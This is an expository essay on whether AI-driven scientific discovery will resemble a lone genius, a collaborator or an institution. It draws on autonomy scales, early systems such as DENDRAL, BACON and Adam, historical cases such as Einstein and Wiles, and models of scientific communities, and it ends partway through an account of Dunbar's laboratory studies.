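# How AI systems could contribute to scientific research: autonomous and collaborative models of discovery

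## What the question is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Automated scientific discovery is the attempt to have computers do work that scientists have traditionally done, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments and proving theorems. Researchers have pursued it since the 1960s, mostly with programs that each handled one narrow task. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can write prose, code and mathematics, have considerably widened the range of tasks that programs can attempt.

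*Quo Vadis?*, a survey by Jedlička (2026), describes how AI systems now settle open problems in mathematics, including a geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős that an OpenAI model disproved in 2026, and propose drug candidates that later show effects in laboratory tests. In their December review *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) nevertheless expect people to remain central to framing problems, judging results and taking responsibility for them.

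People who expect AI to make many more discoveries disagree about how it will do so. It might work like a lone genius, a single system that sees what nobody else has seen. It might work like a colleague, supplying some of the ideas or labour while human scientists supply the rest. Or it might work like an institution, with thousands of AI systems dividing the work and criticising one another. This disagreement rests on an older one about whether breakthroughs in human science, meaning results that change what a field believes or can do, depend on rare individuals or on communities that share knowledge, equipment and criticism. The answer affects what to watch for. The capability of the best model matters if AI works like a genius, but if it works like an institution, the number of copies running and who organises them matter too.

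### The stages of research

A research project has roughly six stages. Someone chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs a test, carries it out, interprets the result and persuades other scientists to accept it. After a failed test, people often go back and form a new hypothesis or even choose a new question.

A system can do one stage of research unaided and depend entirely on people at another. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, makes its predictions without help. But King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that, for systems of this kind, people define the problem, select the training data and set the measure of success. Systems also depend on people near the end of the process. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* argues that AI can almost complete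 the cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back, yet people still decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation.

Sometimes a human and an AI pass the work back and forth several times before reaching a single result. *A Human–AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (Yin, 2026) describes one such case in unusual detail. The theorem concerns chains of spins, which are arrows of fixed length that stand for tiny magnets. In one standard model, each arrow interacts with its nearest neighbour and with the next arrow along. In a simpler model, it interacts with its nearest neighbour and with an outside magnetic field. Yin set out to match the overall thermal behaviour of the two models in very long chains. The work with the AI produced a stronger result, an exact arrow-by-arrow translation from the harder model to the simpler one for chains of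 any length. Two physicists had argued in 1990 that no such translation could exist in three dimensions, because there the order of rotations changes the outcome.

The AI found a way round this. It described each arrow S<sub>i+1</sub> from a viewpoint in which the previous arrow S<sub>i</sub> points straight up, along a fixed direction z, and called the result σ<sub>i</sub>. It then built each new viewpoint from the last by a mirror reflection. Two identities follow:

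S<sub>i</sub> · S<sub>i+1</sub> = z · σ<sub>i</sub>  and  S<sub>i</sub> · S<sub>i+2</sub> = σ<sub>i</sub> · σ<sub>i+1</sub>

The angle between neighbours in the old chain has become an angle to the field, and the angle between arrows two places apart has become an angle between neighbours. The proof relies on the symmetry of reflections and never swaps the order of two rotations, so the 1990 objection does not apply.

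Yin chose the starting problem and the series of models to work through. The AI constructed the proof and noticed that it holds for any form of interaction between the arrows. Yin then noticed that the interaction could differ from place to place along the chain without changing the proof. This division of credit is Yin's own, but it is based on a timestamped transcript of the conversations.

### Agents, AI scientists and verification

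An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps toward a given goal, using tools such as databases, code or laboratory equipment. It often adjusts each action to the result of the last, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and stops. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) represents an agent's behavior as a policy, a rule that selects a sequence of actions given a goal and a set of tools. In the partly autonomous systems that the survey describes, the scientist takes back control once the agent has finished its assigned part of the work.

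An AI scientist is an agent, or a system of agents, built to carry out most or all of the six stages. King uses the term more strictly, for systems that also revise their hypotheses based on experiments. By that definition, it is not enough to predict protein structures, as AlphaFold does, or to write a research paper, as a language model can. The company Sakana AI named one of its systems The AI Scientist. That system generates ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code to test them, and drafts the paper. King classes it as an agentic system instead, so readers can learn little from the label alone about what a system has done.

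Verification means checking whether a proposed result is right, by proof, calculation or experiment. It needs a separate term because language models can produce convincing text that is false. King holds that results must be tested against nature or by formal proof, and that review by another language model is not enough. In mathematics, programs such as Lean can automatically check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Checking a claim about living cells usually requires an experiment. Verification does not show whether a result is worth having, since a correct proof can be of no interest to anyone.

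### One mind or many, with or without humans

The genius, the colleague and the institution differ in how many minds do the work and in whether any of them are human. These two differences are separate, though debates about AI often treat them as one. An AI that works without people could be one model or a large community of agents, and a research community could be all human, all machine or mixed.

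Discovery is autonomous when an AI system carries a project from a question or hypothesis to a checked result with no human decisions in between. It is collaborative when humans and AI systems each contribute part of the work, whether the question, the idea, the experiment or the judgement of the result's worth. Human science before AI falls entirely in the left-hand column below. The examples on the right are approximate.

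| | Humans do or direct the work | AI works from question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| **One mind** | Johannes Kepler finds his third law of planetary motion in 1618 | A single OpenAI model disproves Erdős's geometry conjecture in 2026 |
| **Many minds** | Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents, proposes and ranks biomedical hypotheses under researchers' guidance | The agents of Sakana's The AI Scientist go from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper |

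People still played an important part in both right-hand cases. Mathematicians examined the Erdős proof after the model produced it, and the starting code that people gave The AI Scientist limited what it could investigate.

The boundaries between the rows are no clearer. Kepler had the idea alone, but by his own account, which Heeffer quotes in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, it followed seventeen years of work on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. If Brahe counts as part of the discovery, Kepler moves down a row. Copies of an AI raise the same difficulty, because a hundred agents running on one language model may all make the same mistake. King warns that judgements drawn from the same literature and data can be wrong together, in which case their agreement confirms nothing. So the number of agents probably matters less than how independent they are.

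### Scales of autonomy

Several authors have tried to grade how far a system works without people. King's scale has six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculates or searches on request | Supply the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task and interpret the output |
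| 2 | Links several tasks and may suggest hypotheses | Run the programme and step in repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses experiments, runs them and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective and the permitted actions |
| 4 | Poses its own sub-questions and pursues them across a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

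The same level number means different things on different scales, so a claim of "level 4 autonomy" is hard to interpret unless it names the scale. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, level 4 is the highest. At that level, the researcher provides an idea and a plan, and the agent runs experiment after experiment without waiting for input, which is closer to King's level 3. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also stops at level 4, but pays particular attention to who has the authority to accept a result. At its level 2, the AI may do much of the research while people keep that authority.

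A high level does not indicate good research either. King notes that a level 3 system might find something important while a level 5 system produces trivial or mistaken work. A single number also hides the unevenness between stages that Yin's theorem shows. Guo and colleagues deal with this by grading autonomy against the stages of research. King would have each project record who chose the problem, supplied the main hypothesis, dealt with failures and interpreted the result, and weigh those contributions by importance, so that refilling a bottle of reagent would not count as much as having the decisive idea.

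### Earlier attempts: DENDRAL, BACON and Adam

Work on the program DENDRAL began at Stanford in 1965. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, wanted a real scientific problem for studying how hypotheses arise from data, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and sorts them by mass, and the chemist has to infer the structure of the original molecule. DENDRAL searched through the arrangements of atoms that the rules of chemical bonding allow. It narrowed them down using more specific knowledge, such as the fact that single bonds generally break more easily than double bonds.

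People supplied nearly all of that knowledge. Lederberg devised the original procedure for listing structures, according to *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a retrospective by the project's members. Chemists from the laboratory of Carl Djerassi, an authority on mass spectrometry, then worked with the programmers almost daily to turn their expertise into rules. The team concluded that detailed knowledge of a field contributes more to competent performance than general reasoning power does, an unfashionable view at the time.

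BACON, a series of programs from the late 1970s and 1980s, took nearly the opposite approach. It used very little knowledge of any science and looked for numerical laws with a few general rules. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes these rules. If two quantities rose together, BACON computed their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. When a quantity stayed nearly constant, BACON proposed that as a law.

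These rules are enough to recover Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to go round (P). The first version of BACON received data for three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. D and P rise together, so BACON divides them, and D/P comes to 1, 0.5 and 0.33. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two to get D²/P, which comes to 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these as well. The result, D³/P², equals 1 for all three planets, and Kepler's third law states that this quantity is constant.

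The programmers decided which quantities BACON should compare and which values it should try. Langley and Zytkow, who both worked on BACON, acknowledge that it did not adapt its choice of experiments to what it had observed. Heeffer adds that BACON's makers devised the first set of planetary figures to fit the law exactly, and that a later version with realistic distances received the orbital data in a form found nowhere in Kepler's book. He also thinks that Kepler expected God to have built the heavens on proportions from geometry and music, and tested such proportions against the observations rather than working upwards from the numbers. This account is partly conjecture, since Kepler never explained how he found the law.

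An experiment with people suggests that much of the work of discovery lies in selecting the data. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), fourteen volunteers received the distances and periods of the planets as unlabelled columns of numbers, with no hint that they had to do with astronomy. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Evidently, quite a few people can find the law once somebody has measured the right two quantities and put them side by side.

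Unlike DENDRAL and BACON, Adam, a robotic system that King and colleagues commissioned at the end of 2005, could carry out its own experiments. It studied baker's yeast, looking for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believe the yeast contains but have not linked to a gene. Adam's software chose an orphan enzyme from a model of yeast metabolism, found genes for the same enzyme in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis. To test it, the robot grew yeast lacking the suspected gene, with and without a nutrient expected to affect its growth, and compared the results with the growth of normal yeast. Adam could start up to 1,000 such experiments a day, and each typically ran for four days.

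*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. The team checked three of the conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the existing literature. Adam's builders wrote that paper, but an outside survey, *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, also reports that people intervened in the experimental cycle only to maintain the equipment and restock supplies.

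Adam would be at about level 3 on King's scale. Its builders had chosen the kind of question, the kind of experiment and the model of metabolism that every hypothesis came from. The limits of that model led to at least one mistake. Adam concluded from its growth experiments that a certain gene codes for the enzyme glutaminase. The gene turned out to code for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, and this role could explain the growth pattern equally well. The model did not include this kind of regulation, so Adam could not have proposed the alternative, however many experiments it ran.

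## The case that breakthroughs come from exceptional individuals

Adam could test only the hypotheses that its builders' model of metabolism allowed. According to the individual account of discovery, breakthroughs require someone who can think beyond the existing model, and very few people can. An older version of this view, the heroic theory of invention and scientific development, credits the main discoveries to a small number of great scientists, much as the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle credited history to great men. Critics have long objected that two people often make the same discovery independently.

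People who credit breakthroughs to exceptional individuals can accept that those individuals had help. The mathematician Marcel Grossmann helped Einstein a great deal with general relativity, yet he wrote in a 1920 newspaper article that only intuition and "creative imagination" produce anything new in science (quoted in Sauer 2013, *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*). He added that any competent accountant can calculate better than a great mathematician. On this view, helpers can supply tools and calculations but not the decisive idea, and adding more ordinary researchers does not make up for the absence of the person who would have had it.

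The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has spent much of his career trying to make genius measurable. In *Origins of genius*, Simonton (1999) judges genius by its lasting influence on later generations. He attributes it to a process like Darwinian evolution, in which a scientist produces many ideas and keeps the few that seem likely to survive.

### Many combinations in one mind

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré describes a similar experience in his own discovery of Fuchsian functions, which keep the same values under a certain family of transformations. For fifteen days he tried to prove that no such functions could exist. He sat at his desk for an hour or two each day and tried many combinations of ideas without success. Then one night, after drinking black coffee, he lay awake and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he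 had shown that one class of these functions exists.

Poincaré's next step came on a geological excursion, when he had put mathematics out of his mind. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had been using were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, carried on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

Poincaré thought that conscious effort sets ideas in motion and that the unconscious mind then keeps combining them. Nearly all the combinations are useless, and only the few that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. He believed a second period of conscious work must follow, because the feeling of certainty is sometimes wrong. He noticed that even his false inspirations would have been elegant had they been true, and took this as a sign that ideas were selected for their beauty.

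Poincaré thought that anyone can make new combinations, but that the ability to choose among them is rare. He believed that people who lack the sense of beauty will never be real creators. He also thought that the rules for choosing are too delicate to state, and that no machine could apply them.

Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, expresses this kind of process as a formula. The formula scores an idea's creativity, c, from three quantities between 0 and 1: the probability that the scientist thinks of the idea at the outset (p), how useful the idea proves to be (u), and how much the scientist already knew about its usefulness (v).

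c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Suppose an idea is unlikely to occur to the scientist (p = 0.2), mostly works (u = 0.8) and starts out as a hunch (v = 0.5). Its score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.32. Solving a standard equation by a standard method scores zero, because an expert thinks of the method immediately and knows it will work. A perpetual-motion machine also scores zero, however ingenious its design, because it is useless.

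Because the three factors are multiplied, one low value makes the whole score low, so most ideas score near zero and very few score highly. Scientists also cannot tell beforehand which of their original ideas will work, so producing more good ones means producing more bad ones. Simonton therefore expects the scientists who produce the best work to also produce the most.

The evidence for all this is fairly weak. Poincaré was a single witness writing more than twenty-five years after the events, and he offered his explanation only as a hypothesis. Simonton's formula develops the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1960 theory that creativity consists of blind variation followed by selection. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) admitted that half a century of argument had not settled whether the theory is valid.

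A more important difficulty for the choice between individuals and institutions is that Simonton's model shows how a single mind could make a breakthrough but gives no reason to think that a breakthrough requires one. He deliberately restricts the model to what happens in one scientist's head and leaves out laboratory meetings and other group work. He believes that much, perhaps most, of the greatest scientific creativity fits within that limit. But the formula would work just as well if one person proposed the ideas and twenty others picked out the good ones.

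### Einstein and general relativity

Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity dealt with observers in uniform motion. In 1907, while working at the Swiss patent office, he began looking for a theory that would cover every kind of motion and include gravity. He hoped it would also explain a small anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

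Einstein chose the problem himself. When Max Planck and Walther Nernst came to recruit him for Berlin in 1913, they mainly wanted his help with quantum physics, according to Janssen and Renn (2015), in *History*. The physical ideas that guided him were also his own, above all that gravity and acceleration are closely related and that gravity belongs to the structure of space and time.

By 1912 these ideas had led Einstein to curved spacetime, and he needed mathematics he did not know. "You must help me, or else I'll go crazy," he told Grossmann, a friend from his student days. Einstein later played down this help, writing in a 1915 letter that Grossmann had only guided him through the mathematical literature and had added nothing of substance to the results.

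Sauer uses Einstein's notebook and the two men's joint papers to reconstruct a much larger contribution by Grossmann. Grossmann did find the relevant literature, a calculus that two Italian mathematicians had developed for curved spaces, but he also extended the calculus and adapted it to the physics. He proved that Einstein's law for the energy and momentum of matter holds in any system of coordinates. He also showed Einstein the Riemann tensor, which describes curvature, and several ways of building equations for gravity from it.

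With these tools, the two came very close to the final theory in the winter of 1912–13, but they gave up the promising equations because they could not see how to make them agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak. The theory they published in 1913 used other equations, which held only in a restricted set of coordinate systems.

Michele Besso, an engineer and another old friend, helped Einstein work out what the 1913 theory implied for Mercury's orbit. They got 18 seconds of arc instead of the observed 43. Besso also warned him that August that the theory failed for rotating systems, which it was supposed to cover. Einstein took no notice, and discovered two years later that Besso had been right.

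He then replaced the equations in a series of four papers in November 1915. The first paper returned to equations that he and Grossmann had considered three years earlier, and the last gave the final version:

G<sub>im</sub> = −κ (T<sub>im</sub> − ½ g<sub>im</sub>T)

Here G<sub>im</sub> describes the curvature of spacetime and T<sub>im</sub> the energy and momentum of matter. The quantity g<sub>im</sub> determines distances and times, T is a sum of components of T<sub>im</sub>, and κ is proportional to Newton's gravitational constant. The third paper gave the correct figure for Mercury. Einstein had finished that calculation very quickly because it was a small variation on the one he had done with Besso, whom the paper does not mention.

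The mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem. He had heard Einstein lecture in Göttingen that summer, and he submitted his own paper on 20 November, five days before Einstein's last one. But Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, point to page proofs, discovered in the 1990s, in which Hilbert's equations still do not hold in every coordinate system. *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012) adds that Hilbert rewrote the proofs after Einstein's paper had appeared. A dissenting paper, *How Hilbert has found the Einstein equations before Einstein*, argues that Hilbert had already sent Einstein the right equations on a postcard. The postcard is lost, so this argument relies on inferences from Einstein's reply. In any case, Hilbert was building on a physical theory that Einstein had spent years developing.

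Weinstein (2023), in *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?*, concludes that friends and colleagues enriched the theory but that its framework was mainly Einstein's creation. This seems fair, and it supports much of the individual account. Einstein's case fits less well with the idea that a genius has an unusually good sense of which ideas to keep, because he had almost the right equations in his notebook, dropped them, and defended worse ones for more than two years against a friend's correct objection.

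He also gave an unreliable account of his own discovery, insisting in later life that a purely mathematical principle had led him to the equations. Janssen and Renn find that his writings from the time contradict this, and that physical reasoning probably brought him back to the equations. Poincaré's recollections may deserve similar caution.

### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Few modern discoveries look more like the work of a lone genius than Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Wiles, a British mathematician at Princeton, announced a proof in 1993, after about seven years of work that he had kept secret from nearly everyone.

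Wiles started work on Fermat's problem in 1986 because other people had just reduced it to a different one. That problem was to prove the conjecture that every elliptic curve is modular, which Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had begun to develop in the 1950s. An elliptic curve is, roughly, an equation that sets y² equal to a cubic expression in x. It is modular if it matches a modular form, a highly symmetrical function from a part of mathematics that had seemed remote.

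The connection with Fermat came from Gerhard Frey in the mid-1980s. Suppose that Fermat was wrong, and that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime number p greater than 3. Frey used the supposed solution to write down an elliptic curve:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

This curve would have such strange properties that Frey doubted it could be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what was needed to prove that it was not, and Ken Ribet supplied the missing part in 1986. So if the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture was true, neither Frey's curve nor the solution to Fermat's equation could exist. Wiles needed to prove the conjecture only for a class of curves that includes Frey's.

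Most specialists thought that even this was out of reach. Wiles devised the strategy and most of the argument by himself, though he relied on methods that Barry Mazur and many others had published. He worked in secret until early 1993, when he told one colleague, Nicholas Katz, so that somebody could check the work.

During the formal review that followed the announcement, Katz's questions exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent the autumn trying to close it alone. In January 1994 he brought in Richard Taylor, a former student, but they made little progress for months. That September, while trying to understand why his method failed, Wiles suddenly saw that it could rescue another approach he had abandoned years before. The proof appeared in 1995 as a long paper by Wiles and a shorter one by Wiles and Taylor that contains the step needed to complete it.

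Like the discovery Poincaré described, Wiles's September insight came after long preparation and a failed attempt, and suddenly combined two ideas. Wiles also deserves credit for choosing a problem that others considered hopeless and staying with it. Still, without Ribet's theorem he would have had no route to Fermat's Last Theorem, and without the reviewers he might have published a flawed proof. Working alone seems to have suited him for inventing the argument but not for finding its flaw.

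### How unequal scientists are

Writers choose cases like these because each has a hero, so they cannot show how much of science depends on such people. Counts of papers and citations cover everyone, and they show very large inequalities between scientists.

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers falls off roughly as 1/n². If 10,000 people in some field have written one paper each, Lotka's law predicts about 2,500 with two papers, 1,111 with three, 100 with ten and one with a hundred. If nobody has written more than that, the field has about 16,350 authors and 51,900 papers. The 6% of authors with ten or more papers have written about 45% of the papers.

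Writing many papers is not the same as writing important ones. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues looked at importance in 2016, using the careers of nearly 2,900 physicists and counting the citations that each paper received in its first ten years. They found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same pattern in other creative professions, and *Success and luck in creative careers* states the model that Sinatra's team proposed to explain it:

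impact of a paper = Q × p

Each scientist has a Q that stays the same throughout their career. The other factor, p, represents luck, and the model draws it afresh for every paper from a distribution shared by all scientists in the field. (This p is unrelated to the one in Simonton's formula.) Suppose two scientists, with Q values of 2 and 6, both draw 1, 3 and 20 for their next three papers. The first gets impacts of 2, 6 and 40, and the second gets 6, 18 and 120. Luck can outweigh Q when comparing individual papers, as the first scientist's best paper has more impact than the second's middle one. Over a long career the luck averages out, so researchers can estimate Q from a scientist's whole body of work, and a single famous paper is not enough to produce a high value.

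In the career data, scientists with one big success tend to have others. If there were no Q, and every paper's impact were drawn from one pool common to all scientists, a scientist with one extremely successful paper would do no better than anyone else with their other papers.

This is probably the best statistical evidence for the individual account, though it leaves a large role for chance. It also does not establish what Q consists of. Talent would produce a stable Q, but a good laboratory might too. Citations to a paper with many authors also do not show whose idea it was.

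### Do minor contributions matter?

Even if a few scientists are far more influential than the rest, they might depend on everyone else's work. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to astonishingly mediocre people. Sociologists turned this remark into the Ortega hypothesis, that great advances depend on many minor contributions.

In 1972, Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested whether scientific progress depends on a few exceptional scientists by examining which work physicists cite. Physicists mostly cited work by a small elite. The Coles argued from this that science would hardly slow down if funders supported only excellent research.

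In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran a much larger test on about 870,000 papers from 2003 and the nearly 9.8 million references in them that their database could trace. They reasoned that if the Ortega hypothesis is right, the most cited papers should refer to moderately cited work as often as other papers do. If great work builds mainly on great work, which they call the Newton hypothesis, the most cited papers should refer to highly cited work more often than other papers do.

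The results favoured Newton in all four broad fields they examined. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences and smallest in the social sciences, where the database covered only 3% of the references.

The study shows that leading papers draw heavily on one another, but it cannot show that science could do without its ordinary researchers. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that a notable share of the references in top papers were to medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have existed without it. Reference lists also leave out technicians' work and other practical help, which matter a great deal in the experimental sciences that Ortega was writing about.

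### The Matthew effect

Citations might also become concentrated among a few people for reasons that have little to do with merit. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect, named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew which says that those who have will be given more. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one tends to get the credit. That credit brings more attention and resources, which make the next success easier, so a small early advantage, perhaps even an accidental one, could grow into a very large one.

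*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) applies a related idea to the career data. In its basic model, scientists who write a paper pick a few earlier papers at random, cite them and copy some of their references. Papers that already appear in many reference lists get more citations because there are more places to copy them from. The basic model could not reproduce what Sinatra and colleagues had found, but an upgraded version gave results similar to theirs in simulations, so the career data alone do not prove that Q measures talent.

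Bornmann and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation by repeating their analysis using only references to papers from 2002. Scientists who published in 2003 had mostly written their papers before anyone could know how often others would cite such recent work. The pattern barely changed, which is a good reply to the idea that authors cite papers because the papers are already popular. It is a weaker reply to Merton, because readers in 2002 could see the names on a new paper and knew which of them were famous.

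The timing of successes is a better answer to him. If growing fame brought many more citations, scientists' biggest successes would tend to come late in their careers, and they do not. But some advantages, such as a well-known supervisor or a post at a leading university, are there from the start. These could raise the impact of everything a scientist publishes, early and late, and in the data they would look just like a high Q.

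## The case that breakthroughs come from communities and institutions

If a well-known supervisor or a leading university can raise the impact of everything a scientist publishes, then part of what looks like individual talent comes from the scientist's surroundings. The institutional account of discovery goes further and holds that breakthroughs arise from knowledge, criticism, equipment and labour spread across many people. Its institutions include universities, laboratories, and shared practices such as publishing results and reviewing papers.

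On this view, the way scientists are connected and organised makes a large difference to what they discover, even if some scientists are far better than others. Several writers have tried to work out how it makes this difference.

### Coordination without a director

The chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) argues in *The Republic of Science* that scientists can coordinate their work with nobody in charge. He contrasts them with people shelling peas, who would shell just as many if each sat in a separate room. Isolated scientists would soon run out of worthwhile problems, because new problems come from other people's results.

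Polanyi then imagines a group trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among them does not work, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. Giving everyone a full copy of the puzzle is hardly better than leaving it to the best individual. The group does much better if everyone works on one puzzle in sight of the others, so that when one person fits a piece, the others can see what to try next. If a director told everyone where to look, the group could act only on what that one person noticed. In science, publication lets researchers see what others have found.

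This arrangement needs some way of deciding which results to trust, and nobody understands more than a small part of science. Polanyi argues that scientists can also judge the fields next to their own. Their areas of competence overlap, so chains of people who trust each other's judgement connect astronomy to medicine, though no single person can assess both. The resulting standards reward originality but also screen out what seems implausible. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments in which hydrogen atoms appeared to give a metal wire impossibly large amounts of energy. Other physicists could find no fault in the experiments but ignored them, and Polanyi thinks they were right to. He admits that this screening sometimes suppresses good work for a while.

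Polanyi's jigsaw analogy makes science look easier than it is, because scientists can argue for decades over whether a result fits, while anyone can see whether a puzzle piece does. Polanyi was also campaigning against government planning of research, and his evidence consists largely of British planning schemes that achieved nothing. He also accepts part of the individual account, since he credits scientific progress everywhere to "the initiative of original minds".

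### Why some scientists should use the worse method

Polanyi expected scientists who choose their own problems to spread themselves out sensibly. The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, shows why they might not. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule, much like the scientists who sought the structure of DNA. They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays, and nobody finds the structure if only model-building can reveal it.

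In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is:

P(n) = p × (1 − e<sup>−kn</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as workers are added. Suppose there are ten scientists, p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and k is 0.5 for both. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances can be added.

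| Scientists using X-rays | Scientists building models | Chance that X-rays succeed | Chance that models succeed | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 7 | 3 | 58% | 23% | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 57% | 26% | 83% |
| 3 | 7 | 47% | 29% | 76% |

The community does best when four of the ten scientists use the method that all ten consider worse. If nine are already using X-rays, the tenth would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of a solution by joining them, but nearly 12 points by being the first to build models.

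Kitcher suggests that ambition can produce a good split between methods even if nobody cares about the community. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. With all ten on X-rays, each has about a 6% chance of the prize, while the first to switch to building models would have nearly 12%. People keep switching until seven are using X-rays and three are building models, when nobody can gain by moving. The chance of a solution is then 81%, much higher than if all ten had conscientiously picked the best method.

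Ambition does not always lead scientists to try different approaches. Some methods produce little until enough people use them, so a scientist who switches alone gains nothing, and a large community can get stuck on one approach. Kitcher thinks laboratory heads can help here because they can move a whole group at once. He also assumes that scientists know the odds of success, which real scientists can only guess.

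Some historical cases fit this idea. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Their persistence may have been unreasonable, but it helped geology.

### When sharing results does harm

The open publication that Polanyi relied on can also destroy this useful variety. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it.

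When the four compare results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and all of them go back to the old treatment. Nobody then produces evidence about the new one, so the mistake is permanent. If the optimist had known only her own result, her confidence would have fallen to 0.56 and she would have run another test. With the odds Zollman chose, this kind of bad luck happens 16% of the time.

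He then simulated larger groups thousands of times. In some, the researchers formed a ring in which each saw only two neighbours' results, and in others everyone saw all the results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. Unlucky results misled only a few neighbours at a time, so others carried on testing.

This result soon became well known among philosophers of science, but it depends heavily on the values chosen for the simulations. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested a wider range of values. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage disappeared once the new treatment worked 52.5% of the time. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers, even at the original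 success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of simulations and the ring in all of them. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

So restricting communication helps only when the question is hard, whether because the options are nearly equal, the group is small or the data are scarce. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than hiding good data. Some researchers could stubbornly keep testing the unpopular option, or everyone could agree on how much evidence they need before dropping it. They did find support for Zollman's more general conclusion that a community needs a period of disagreement. In a recent survey of the field, Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between networks and belief "quite complex". The question of whether to restrict communication will arise again with communities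 of AI agents, which can share every result instantly.

### Inside four biology laboratories

Models like these show what could happen in a community. To find out what scientists actually do, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He soon noticed that many new ideas appeared at the weekly laboratory meetings, where one member presents recent work and the others question it. He explains in *How scientists think* that recording these meetings let him study reasoning as it happened, whereas scientists he interviewed often could not remember how an idea had developed.

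He looked closely at how one laboratory dealt with surprises. At four of its meetings, members reported 22 expected results, 18 unexpected ones and 30 from exploratory experiments where nobody had made a prediction. The unexpected results led to 176 exchanges between members, while the expected ones led to only 23. Twelve of the 18 surprises prompted new hypotheses. Volunteers in many psychology experiments, by contrast, tend to look for evidence that supports their first guess. However, the scientists did ignore some surprises, mainly early in a project when the result did not threaten a central assumption of the field.

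Colleagues also corrected each other's conclusions. In an HIV laboratory, one researcher drew 11 general conclusions from his data during a talk, and the others narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. In about 30% of the inferences that Dunbar examined there, more than one person supplied the premises.

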